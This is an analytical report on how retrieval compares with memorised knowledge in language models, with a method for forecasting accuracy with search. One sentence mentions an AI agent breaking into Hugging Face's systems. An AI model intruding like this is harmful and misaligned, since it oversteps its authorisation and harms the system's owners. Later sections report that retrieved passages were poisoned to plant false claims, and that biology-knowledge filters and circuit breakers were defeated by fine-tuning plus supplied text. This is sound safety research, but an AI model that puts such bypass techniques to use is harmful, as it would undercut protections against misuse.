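On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, this smaller model needed a datastore of less than 100 billion tokens to beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had no retrieval. Retrieval therefore helped at least as much as nearly doubling the parameters on those tests. On MMLU and MedQA, the smaller model never beat the larger one, even with retrieval.

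Building the datastore took much less compute than training a model on the same text. A retriever with 177 million parameters processes each token once, using about two FLOPs per parameter, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 120 times as much compute. For a given training compute budget, Shao and colleagues got higher scores by using some of it to build a datastore, but they did not count the compute needed to process retrieved passages for each question.

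### Searching the training data again

A datastore can help even if it contains nothing new. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models and then let them retrieve from the same datasets they had been trained on. The retriever picked 100 candidate documents for each question, and a second model reordered them. The multipliers in this table are the published ones, and the last column is calculated from the scores:

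| Parameters | Training FLOPs | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute multiplier | Lowest possible g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 23% |
| 12.6 billion | 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 23% |
| 23.3 billion | 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 23% |
| 36.8 billion | 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 23% |
| 77.8 billion | 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | 23% |

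The average multiplier is 4.9. To get these numbers, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the five scores without retrieval, where x is training compute and y is accuracy:

y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log10 x − log10(2.48 × 10^22))))

A model that guesses gets 0.25, because MMLU questions have four options. The curve levels off at 0.9407, which they took as the highest achievable score. For the 23.3-billion-parameter model, the calculation goes as follows:

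1. Its accuracy with retrieval is 0.7410, which is 0.4910 above guessing.
2. Dividing 0.6907 by 0.4910 gives 1.4067, so the exponential term must equal 0.4067.
3. The natural logarithm of 0.4067 is −0.8996. Dividing by −0.7968 gives 1.129.
4. The matching compute is 2.48 × 10^22 × 10^1.129, or 3.34 × 10^23 FLOPs.
5. Dividing by the 7.04 × 10^22 FLOPs actually used gives 4.74.

The models all had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size. A multiplier of 4.74 therefore corresponds to a model with 2.2 times the parameters, or about 51 billion.

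The multiplier's second decimal place means little, and "four to six" is a fair summary. The score of 74.1% lies between those of the two largest models without retrieval, and interpolating between them gives a multiplier of 5.7. Using the curve's value for the 23.3-billion-parameter model's compute, instead of the true figure, gives 4.3.

The fall to 2.9 is also uncertain. With retrieval, the two largest models scored higher than any model in the study did without it, so their multipliers depend on extending the curve past the data. The curve also overestimates the largest model's score without retrieval by more than a point. Taking both of that model's scores from the curve gives a multiplier of 4.0, the same as for the second-largest model.

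The recovered share is much steadier. Retrieval corrected at least 23% of the misses at every model size, over a 130-fold range of compute. The gain shrank from 12 points to under 6 because the larger models had fewer misses to correct. This is one test with one retriever, but a forecaster would do better here to assume a constant recovered share, g, than a constant multiplier.

The average multiplier was 6.2 for science and mathematics subjects and 2.5 for the humanities, although Fang and colleagues had expected retrieval to help most with questions that depend on recall. They suggest that technical knowledge may be harder to absorb in pretraining, or that the extra text lets the model process the question more. About 14% of MMLU's questions appeared in the datasets, but removing the overlapping documents hardly changed the result, so leaked questions don't explain the MMLU gains.

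They also gave the datastore to Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on far more text per parameter:

| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Lowest possible g |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.5% | 74.0% | 74% |
| MMLU | 71.6% | 77.7% | 21% |
| Math-500 | 48.7% | 56.8% | 16% |
| GPQA | 30.6% | 34.8% | 6% |

On SimpleQA, this small model scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o did from memory. On MMLU, the multiplier was about 3.6. Having the model answer repeatedly with varied documents and taking the most common answer raised it to 11.1. Repeated answers gave a multiplier of 2.1 even without retrieval, so the datastore accounts for only part of the 11.1.

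The quality of the datastore matters too. Many copies of Wikipedia prepared for language models leave out tables and information boxes. Replacing one such copy with a newer and more complete one raised the SimpleQA score from 55.4% to 69.0%, with no change to the model.

### How large a datastore is worth building

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, varied model size, training text and datastore size separately. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. They then fitted this law to the results on each of nine tests:

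L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − C·n^(−δ)·s^(−ζ)·log(1 + η·r)

- **L** is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability.
- **n, d and r** are the numbers of parameters, training tokens and datastore tokens, in billions.
- **s** is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by 10.
- **A and α** describe how L falls as the model grows, and **B and β** how it falls with more training text. **L₀** is the level that neither can get below.
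- **C** sets the size of the gain from retrieval. A positive **δ** means that larger models gain less, and a positive **ζ** that models with more training per parameter gain less.
- **η** sets how soon the gain appears as the datastore grows.

For Natural Questions, the fitted values are C = 0.01321, δ = 0.604, ζ = 0.258 and η = 10^6. For a model with a billion parameters, ten billion training tokens and a datastore of a billion tokens, n and s are both 1, so retrieval lowers L by 0.01321 × log(1,000,001), or about 0.18 with a natural logarithm. A datastore 20 times larger lowers it by 0.22. Tripling the model's size, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, roughly halves the reduction.

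The law shouldn't be used for very small datastores. On every test, η reached the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, so the data don't show where the gain begins. Taken literally, the law implies that a million tokens, the length of several novels, would provide half the benefit of a billion.

In the measurements themselves, a datastore with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain, so a billion-parameter model would hardly need more than a billion tokens to search. That seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' results, which kept improving up to 1.4 trillion tokens. One likely reason is that Singh and colleagues filled their datastores with randomly chosen web text, which rarely contains a particular obscure fact. They found that the retrieved text was often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Such text can make the correct answer more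 probable without making it the model's first choice, and the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions and SimpleQA barely changed. A company that needs specific facts shouldn't limit its datastore to one token per parameter.

The choice of measure also affects which models benefit most. Smaller models with less training gained more in perplexity on most tests, but larger models with more training gained more in accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests where the researchers could fit it. If retrieval raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 4% and that of a wrong answer from 2% to 8%, perplexity improves a lot, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. A larger model is better at telling which answer the retrieved passage supports.

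This is consistent with the shrinking gains in Fang and colleagues' study if accuracy gains rise while models are learning to use a passage, then fall once models have few wrong answers left to correct. The smallest model in that study had twice as many parameters as the largest one here.

Singh and colleagues also calculated how many training tokens each datastore token could replace. Text was more useful for training than for retrieval up to about five training tokens per parameter, after which one datastore token replaced more than one training token. On Natural Questions, each datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens at one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred.

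Retrieval can replace many training tokens even when it improves performance only slightly. At ten training tokens per parameter, a datastore token replaced about one training token on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and more than 1,200 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. More training text barely improves performance on CommonsenseQA, so matching even a small gain from retrieval would take a very large amount of it.

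Most of the benefit came from giving models access to text they had already trained on. For models with at least 728 million parameters, a datastore of this text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from new text. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' results and with the earlier evidence that models retain little of what they see only a few times.

Retrieval did little for grade-school mathematics problems, which already contain the facts needed to solve them. The retriever returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Fang and colleagues found a clear gain on harder mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, but 32% of those problems were in their datasets. The gain shrank but didn't disappear when they removed the overlapping documents.

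### Training a model to search from the start

In the studies since RETRO, researchers added retrieval to models that had learned to predict text without it. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) instead puts searches into the pretraining text, a method called Search-Native Pretraining.

A language model first marked places in ordinary documents where a search could help predict what came next. In a sentence about Dante's birth, for example, it might insert the query "Dante birthplace" just before "Florence". It wrote each query from the preceding text only, because a model in use hasn't yet generated the rest of its answer. The researchers ran the queries on an index of 134 million web documents, inserted the results, and dropped searches whose results shared too few words with the text that followed.

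The new models, called QueryLM, trained on the expanded documents. The researchers masked the loss on the retrieved text, so errors in predicting it didn't affect the weights. QueryLM therefore learned to write queries and use the results when predicting the document, but it wasn't directly trained to memorize the results.

Each QueryLM had an ordinary counterpart of the same size, trained with the same compute on more original text. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of short questions, with web search for both models. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary models received QueryLM's queries and results. After it, every model wrote its own queries. The marking also changed, so only scores from the same stage are comparable:

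| Parameters | Ordinary, before fine-tuning | QueryLM, before fine-tuning | Ordinary, after search-heavy fine-tuning | QueryLM, after search-heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5% | 24.8% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6% | 30.3% | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 32.0% | 36.9% | 39.4% |

Fine-tuning on many examples of search removed most of QueryLM's lead. With a more typical fine-tuning mixture, QueryLM still led by about six or seven points.

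Ponkshe and colleagues say that their 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM beat or matched a compute-matched ordinary model with 3.3 billion parameters. Their training figures show that the ordinary model's compute matched that of the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM and was 5.2 times that of the smaller QueryLM. Before fine-tuning, the smaller QueryLM beat the ordinary model on all eight sets. After search-heavy fine-tuning, it averaged 36.0% against the ordinary model's 36.9%, close enough to call a tie. Learning to search during pretraining was therefore worth roughly a fivefold increase in compute, even when both models could search.

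The 400-million-parameter QueryLM averaged 24.8% with search, while SmolLM3-3B, an open model trained with about 6,700 times as much compute, averaged 23.6% without it. This comparison is more dramatic but less informative, because only QueryLM could search, and its average without search was 8.8%. Even with search, QueryLM scored higher on only three of the eight sets, and SmolLM3-3B scored higher on all four that require combining facts.

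As in Braintrust's test, a large closed-book gap nearly disappeared with search. After search-heavy fine-tuning, the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM scored 36.9% with one web search, and its ordinary counterpart scored 36.8%. Without search, they scored 5.0% and 15.4%, respectively.

QueryLM's reliance on sources can be a weakness when a source is wrong. The researchers altered passages to support false claims, such as that Albert Einstein was born in 1889 instead of 1879. After search-heavy fine-tuning, these passages shifted QueryLM's preferences towards the false answers more than they shifted those of the ordinary models.

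Earlier models of this type looked up facts in a prepared table instead of searching documents. LMLM, which Linxi Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, writes an entity and a relation, such as "Alaska" and "Capital", and receives the stored value, "Juneau". *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and Godey, 2026) describes a successor that uses continuous queries. In Ponkshe and colleagues' tests, this successor requested a fact without writing a query in words.

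With comparable sources, QueryLM was no better overall than LMLM or Co-LMLM. Before fine-tuning, a small version trained on Wikipedia averaged 5.7%, compared with 6.9% for LMLM, and a version trained for longer on web text averaged 19.8%, compared with 19.1% for Co-LMLM. QueryLM's advantage is that it can switch to a better search engine. Web search raised the average of the version trained on web text to 27.7%.

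### Hiding names during training

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and tried to stop models from learning facts about people, places and organizations. Before training, software replaced their names with labels, so "Dante was born in Florence" might become "PERSON12 was born in PLACE7". Each label stayed the same within a document, so a model could still learn to follow who did what, but it couldn't connect facts about Dante across documents. Dates and numbers remained, and the software missed 10% to 13% of names.

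The same software hides the names in each question and in any passages that come with it. The model answers with a label, and the software restores the name.

On LAMA, a test of simple facts, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% closed-book after ordinary training and 3.9% after training with hidden names. The second score doesn't measure how much that model had stored, because its questions had hidden names too, and nobody could say where "PERSON12" was born without a document.

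The results with documents are more useful. When a retriever supplied Wikipedia passages, training with hidden names raised accuracy from 35.7% to 44.9% on Natural Questions and from 52.8% to 63.4% on TriviaQA. Cohen and colleagues report relative gains of 20% to 25% on all their retrieval tests, but the score on FEVER, a fact-checking test, rose from 79.6 to 84.2, a relative gain of about 6%.

The models trained with hidden names were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy. After training on 20 billion tokens, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.4 percentage points for the ordinary model and 7.6 for the model trained with hidden names. When the models could choose whether to search, the one trained with hidden names searched 56% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, and gave fewer unsupported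 answers.

This partly supports Karpathy's idea of a model with little encyclopedic knowledge. But hiding names removes only some knowledge. A model can still learn that lilies are poisonous to cats, since neither "lilies" nor "cats" is a name, and these models did better than ordinary ones on tests of common sense. They were also small, had at most 20 billion tokens of pretraining, and needed fine-tuning on each test's training questions. It is unknown whether a large general assistant would have the same benefits.

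### Paying for retrieval with every question

Training a model takes compute once, but retrieval adds compute to every question. For Singh and colleagues' billion-parameter model, processing the query and five long passages took about 1.2 × 10^13 FLOPs. After 49 million questions, this would equal the compute used in the model's longest training run. Indexing can also take a lot of compute. They used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, so indexing the largest datastore for their 30-million-parameter model took 12 times as much compute as training the model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, indexing took about a quarter as much compute as training.

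In the worked example from Fang and colleagues' curve, retrieval let a model with 23.3 billion parameters match one with 51 billion, which saved 2.6 × 10^23 FLOPs of training. If each question and answer takes 500 tokens and retrieval adds 5,000, then at two FLOPs per parameter for each token, the smaller model with retrieval uses about 2.1 × 10^14 more FLOPs per question than the larger one without it. This extra computation would cancel the training saving after about 1.3 billion questions. A company's internal assistant might never answer that many, while a popular chatbot could do so within days. The chatbot may still need retrieval for facts that are more recent than its training data.

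A search agent uses up the saving faster. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, and each returned up to 2,560 tokens. If the 23.3-billion-parameter model processed that much text once per question, the saving would last for only about 100 million questions. A capable agent might also gain far more from its searches than these models did from one or two, but these studies didn't measure how much pretraining long searches can replace.

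## Projecting knowledge-dependent capability

A company that plans to use a model for fact-checking next year has to estimate the accuracy of a model that doesn't exist yet. The identity from paired tests, S = C(1 − h) + (1 − C)g, splits accuracy with search (S) into three parts: the share of questions the model will answer correctly from memory (C), the share of its wrong answers that search will correct (g), and the share of its right answers that search will make wrong (h). More training text may raise C, while a better search engine raises g. A single trend line through past scores with search would mix these causes.

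The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the task and the tools the model will have.
2. Choose a series of past scores from a similar task with similar tools.
3. Check that the scores aren't too close to the ceiling to show a trend.
4. Project C, g and h separately, then combine them.
5. Give a range, and list what would make the forecast fail.

### Choosing a series

Suppose a guidebook publisher wants a model with web search to answer its editors' short factual questions, such as when a museum opened. The best scores for projecting how well models will do this come from the publisher's own tests. It collects 1,000 old questions with checked answers, then runs this year's model and last year's on them, with and without search.

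Public tests are a weaker substitute. AA-Omniscience can show how recall is improving in law or health, but it has no run with search, so it can't be used to estimate g. Humanity's Last Exam has scores with and without tools, but its organizers removed questions that were easy to look up, so its recovered share would be far too low an estimate for a guidebook.

The method also has to stay the same throughout the series. Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified, a test by Haas and colleagues, on many models. Until August 2026, its prompt contained only the question, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI then began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asking for their best guess. Among the retested models, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired the old scores because,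 on a chart combining both sets, models that had often declined would have seemed to gain a lot of knowledge suddenly.

To check for saturation, a forecaster can borrow a rule from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute combines many benchmarks into one index. The index includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range are little help in telling which of two models is better. Before applying this rule, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer key. In the original version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers were faulty, so a score of 50% on those tiers counts as 88% after the adjustment.

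The publisher finds that this year's model scores 55% from memory and 94.4% with search. The score with search is too high to show much of a trend, but the score from memory can still rise a lot.

### Projecting C, g and h

Last year's model answered 41% of the publisher's questions from memory, and this year's answered 55%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve over time. It is therefore safer to extend the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, than to add the same 14 points each year, which would eventually give a score above 100%. The odds rose from 41/59 to 55/45, a factor of 1.76. Another rise by the same factor would give odds of 2.15, or 68%, next year, compared with 69% from adding 14 points.

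The two methods hardly differ here, but they can differ a lot when a series is rising fast. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience went from 39% to 68% in a year. A straight line gives 97% for late 2027, and constant growth in the odds gives 88%. Both projections are weak because they rest on only two points, and especially because Artificial Analysis changed the questions between them.

For g and h, the publisher counts how the marks changed between the two runs. Search recovered 90% of this year's misses (g = 0.90) and spoiled 2% of the right answers (h = 0.02). The publisher assumes that both will stay the same. The table also shows a task on which search recovers only half of the misses:

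| | S when C = 55% | S when C = 68% | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.90, h = 0.02 | 94.4% | 95.4% | 1.0 |
| g = 0.50, h = 0.02 | 76.4% | 82.6% | 6.2 |

So 13 points of extra recall add only one point for the publisher. Rearranging the identity shows why:

S = g + C(1 − h − g)

If g and h stay fixed, S is a straight line in C with slope 1 − h − g. In the publisher's case, the slope is 1 − 0.02 − 0.90, or 0.08. Out of every 100 answers the model newly remembers, search would have found 90 anyway and now turns two wrong, leaving a net gain of eight. When g is 0.50, the slope is 0.48, so the same improvement in memory raises S six times as much.

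### When knowledge changes the search

This calculation holds g fixed while C rises, which is its weak point. A model that knows more may write better queries and recognize the right page more often. Letting g and h depend on C gives a longer expression for the slope:

dS/dC = 1 − h − g + (1 − C)(dg/dC) − C(dh/dC)

Suppose g rises by three points for every ten-point rise in C, and h doesn't change. When C rises from 55% to 68%, g rises from 0.90 to 0.939. S then rises by 2.3 points to 96.7%, more than twice the gain the simple slope implies.

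Results on EvoBrowseComp are consistent with this. The largest Qwen3.5 model found far more answers with search than the smallest did, even though neither could answer more than a few of the questions without it. But larger models also reason better, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from knowledge.

The simple slope can also be too high, because the questions a model still misses as it learns more tend to be difficult, and search may recover a smaller share of them. In Braintrust's test of recent events, GLM-5.2 recovered about 79% of its misses with search. If GPT-5.6 Terra had recovered the same share, it would have scored 89.5% with search, but it scored 84.8%. But in Fang and colleagues' experiments, the recovered share stayed near 23% at all five model sizes. A forecaster without better data should probably keep g constant and try a few values on either side.

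Better data would include per-question scores from several models that differ in C but use the same search tool and limits. The tester could then compare g only on questions that all the models miss closed-book, so that every model faces equally hard questions. If g still rises with C, the models with higher C are better at searching, though perhaps because they reason better.

A researcher could isolate the effect of knowledge by training two copies of one model and giving one of them extra text about a subject, but none of the answers to the test. Any difference in g would come from background knowledge. An easier experiment is to give the weaker model the stronger model's queries. If the weaker model scores much higher with them, its own queries were the problem.

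### Putting a range on the forecast

The publisher decides that C could be anywhere from 62% to 74% next year, g from 0.85 to 0.93, and h from 0.01 to 0.05. Changing one of them at a time, with the others at their central values, shows which matters most:

- The whole range of C moves S by 1.0 point.
- The whole range of g moves S by 2.6 points.
- The whole range of h moves S by 2.7 points.

S is 91% with all three at their worst and 97% with all three at their best. The publisher would therefore learn more from studying its search tool than from a better forecast of recall. The publisher shouldn't treat g and h as independent, since a bad search engine can both lower g and raise h.

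Some of this uncertainty comes from sample size. The model missed 450 of the 1,000 questions closed-book, so the 95% margin on g is about three points either way. Another 1,000 questions would reduce the margin to about two points.

A trend can also change speed. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' overall capability as a forecaster would have in September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A similar surprise in recall would barely affect the publisher, because its slope is 0.08, but it would matter a great deal for a model that can't search.

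### What could break the projection

A change in access to the web can move S more than years of progress in recall. These are made-up but plausible values for the publisher's task:

| Situation | g | h | S when C = 55% | S when C = 68% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.90 | 0.02 | 94.4% | 95.4% | 0.08 |
| Many useful pages blocked | 0.80 | 0.02 | 89.9% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Many misleading pages | 0.80 | 0.10 | 85.5% | 86.8% | 0.10 |
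| Search for a random half of the questions | 0.45 | 0.01 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 0.54 |
| No search | 0 | 0 | 55.0% | 68.0% | 1.00 |

Blocking is already spreading. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* reports that Cloudflare, which delivers content for nearly 20% of the internet, planned to introduce new default settings on September 15, 2026. On pages with advertisements, these block bots that collect training data and agents that fetch pages for a user, but allow crawlers that only index pages for search. A crawler that does several of these jobs, as Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's do, gets the strictest setting that applies. Site owners can change the defaults, and Cloudflare is preparing a system to charge bots per request.

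Under these rules, an agent may find a page in its search results but be unable to open it, and would then have to answer from the snippet. In Walters and colleagues' test, such answers were outdated about five times as often as those that cited an opened page. Blocking training bots could also slow the growth of C. But many facts appear on several sites, as the news study's BBC questions showed, so the loss would be largest for facts that only one site publishes.

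Price and delay limit how much a model can search. Meta charges $2.50 per 1,000 web searches and $1.25 per million input tokens for its Muse Spark 1.1 model, according to The Batch. A question that needs one search and 2,560 tokens of results would cost about 0.6 cents, before counting the answer. A question that needs 22 such searches, the average for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, would cost at least 12.5 cents, or $125,000 for a million questions. If each search takes two seconds and depends on the one before, 22 searches take 44 seconds, which is too long a pause in a phone call.

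Other users can't send their questions to a search engine. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company analysed the logs with GLM-5.2 on its own machines so that no credentials or attacker data went to another company. A public search query could have leaked the same information. In such cases the model can search only the files its owner has collected, so a forecaster has to measure g on those files. With no files and no connection, S equals C, and a one-point gain in C raises S by one point.

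Misleading pages hurt accuracy more in models that know more, because these models have more right answers to lose. At h = 0.10, search turns 5.5 points of right answers into wrong ones when C is 55%, and 6.8 points when C is 68%. More recall still helps, but less than it would if the pages were blocked instead of misleading. A forecaster who expects more false or machine-written pages should raise h as well as lower g.

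### Hazardous knowledge

Developers and governments also want to forecast whether a model could help someone do harm. One precaution is to remove text on dangerous subjects before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without certain biology texts. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep the harmless ones.

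The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. O'Brien and colleagues had to measure recall carefully, because always picking the longest option scored 46% on the multiple-choice test they started from, when guessing should give 25%. When the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered ones scored about the same as chance.

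O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so filtering had reduced C but left them able to use a source. With the publisher's values for g and h, cutting C from 55% to zero would lower S only from 94.4% to 90%. This calculation probably understates the protection from filtering, since the models were given the right text in the test, and a model that knows nothing about a subject may struggle to find that text itself.

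A further safeguard, called circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing of a harmful subject breaks down. Models with this training mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract. All the defences failed when an attacker combined further training with supplied text. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could filter the training data and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

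They also argue that where a search tool would defeat the filter, the model may add little, because the person could search directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of written biology problems, gives some evidence against this. Novices with internet access alone answered about 5% correctly, and those who also had language models answered over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure fits the increase in the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

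A model's correct answers don't guarantee that the person using it will succeed in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt biology tasks without human guidance. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

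That difference is not significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with models got further through the steps of most tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

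The trial also gives reason to be cautious about forecasts. Before it, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Both rates and the predicted benefit were much too high. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video.

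Forecasters shouldn't apply these results to the much stronger models of late 2026 or to people with more training. But a forecast of S covers only correct answers, so if the task ends with a person doing something difficult by hand, the forecaster needs a separate estimate of how often that person succeeds after getting the right answer.

### A quarter of the Artificial Analysis index

Many forecasts start from a composite index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It may depend heavily on recall even if the models it ranks normally have search. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights for version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience has 15%, made up of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations, and HLE-Diamond has 10%. Models take both without tools, so a quarter of the index is closed-book. (GDP.pdf, with another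 5%, has no tools either, but it gives the model a long document to answer from.)

A ten-point gain in AA-Omniscience accuracy adds one point to the index through the accuracy part. The effect on the other part depends on what the model used to do with the questions it now gets right. Take a model with 50% right answers, 25% wrong answers and 25% abstentions:

| Source of the ten new right answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate, before and after | Change in index |
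|---|---|---|
| All were wrong before | 50% → 37.5% | +1.6 |
| Half were wrong, half were abstentions | 50% → 50% | +1.0 |
| All were abstentions before | 50% → 62.5% | +0.4 |

In the last row, the model's hallucination rate rises only because the same 25 wrong answers are now a larger share of the 40 responses that aren't correct. If the extra knowledge also raised the score on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond by ten points, the index would rise by another half point.

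A one-point difference on the index can matter. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. For the guidebook publisher, though, ten more points of recall add only 0.8 points of accuracy with search. If the index tested the same facts with search and gave them the same 10% weight, the model's score would rise by 0.08 points instead of one.

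The closed-book share of the index has fallen a little. In June 2026, HLE, AA-Omniscience and GPQA together made up 30% of the index, according to the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1. Scores from different versions can't be compared over time. The top score fell from 60 in July to 58 in October because the tests had become harder. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for tracking models over time, which is a better starting point for a forecast.

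### How the Epoch index treats tools

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed weights. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best explain all the scores together. Writing θ for capability, D for difficulty and α for slope, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − D)))

A model scores 50% on average when its capability θ equals the benchmark's difficulty D. The odds of a right answer are e^(α(θ − D)), so if capability grows by the same amount each year, the odds grow by the same factor each year. The publisher assumes this steady growth in capability when forecasting C.

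The slope determines how quickly a benchmark saturates. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs only about 13 more points. For comparison, GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including SimpleQA Verified, TriviaQA, HLE and some that need tools, such as DeepResearchBench. No model has taken every test, and the fit gives more weight to tests that separate models clearly, so a closed-book test's weight isn't simply one fifty-ninth.

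It is less clear how Epoch AI handles tools. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest. It gives reasoning effort and inference provider as examples of settings that can vary, but not tools. This matters little for SimpleQA Verified, because Epoch AI runs that test itself, but it takes HLE scores from an outside leaderboard. If a score with tools were included, it could inflate the model's ECI. On a test with WeirdML's slope, going from 45% to 55% looks like five extra points of capability, although the model's other scores would dilute the effect. Epoch AI publishes the source of each score, so a forecaster can check for this.

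A forecast of ECI is also a rough guide to recall. The index describes a model with one number, but Li found that reasoning has improved much faster than knowledge in models of a given size. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, found similar specialization in other areas. Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of locating photographs. Ho and colleagues suggest that extending a single benchmark's own scores may be a better way to forecast it.

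### Should an index include closed-book tests?

When Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests in January 2026, the researcher Aravind Sundar welcomed the change. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* quotes him as saying that "intelligence is being measured less by recall and more by economically useful action". People who use a model with search every day have good reason to agree. Artificial Analysis says its index covers tasks that reflect real-world use, but few people now ask a model for an obscure fact with search turned off, so a quarter of the index is a lot to give to such questions. That weighting also rewards developers for storing facts in models that could look them up.

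But the same revision that Sundar praised also added AA-Omniscience, and such a test is worth keeping for practical reasons. If Artificial Analysis ran short factual questions with search, most leading models would score in the nineties, on the flat part of the curve where a test can't separate them. The scores would also change whenever the search engine did. Without C, nobody can calculate g or tell whether a model that improved with search has become better at finding answers or has learned more.

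Closed-book tests therefore belong in a set of published results, but a fixed 25% of a headline number suits only some readers. Anyone who needs a different weight can take them out. For version 5.0, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100:

index without closed-book tests = (index − 0.10 × accuracy − 0.05 × (100 − hallucination rate) − 0.10 × HLE-Diamond) / 0.75

A model with an index of 58, an accuracy of 60, a hallucination rate of 60 and an HLE-Diamond score of 50 gets 13 of its points from closed-book tests. Without those tests, it scores 60. A rival with the same index and HLE-Diamond score but an accuracy of 40 and a hallucination rate of 20 also gets 13 points from the tests and scores 60 without them, even though it answers far fewer questions correctly and guesses much less. A buyer choosing between the two would still have to look at the separate scores.
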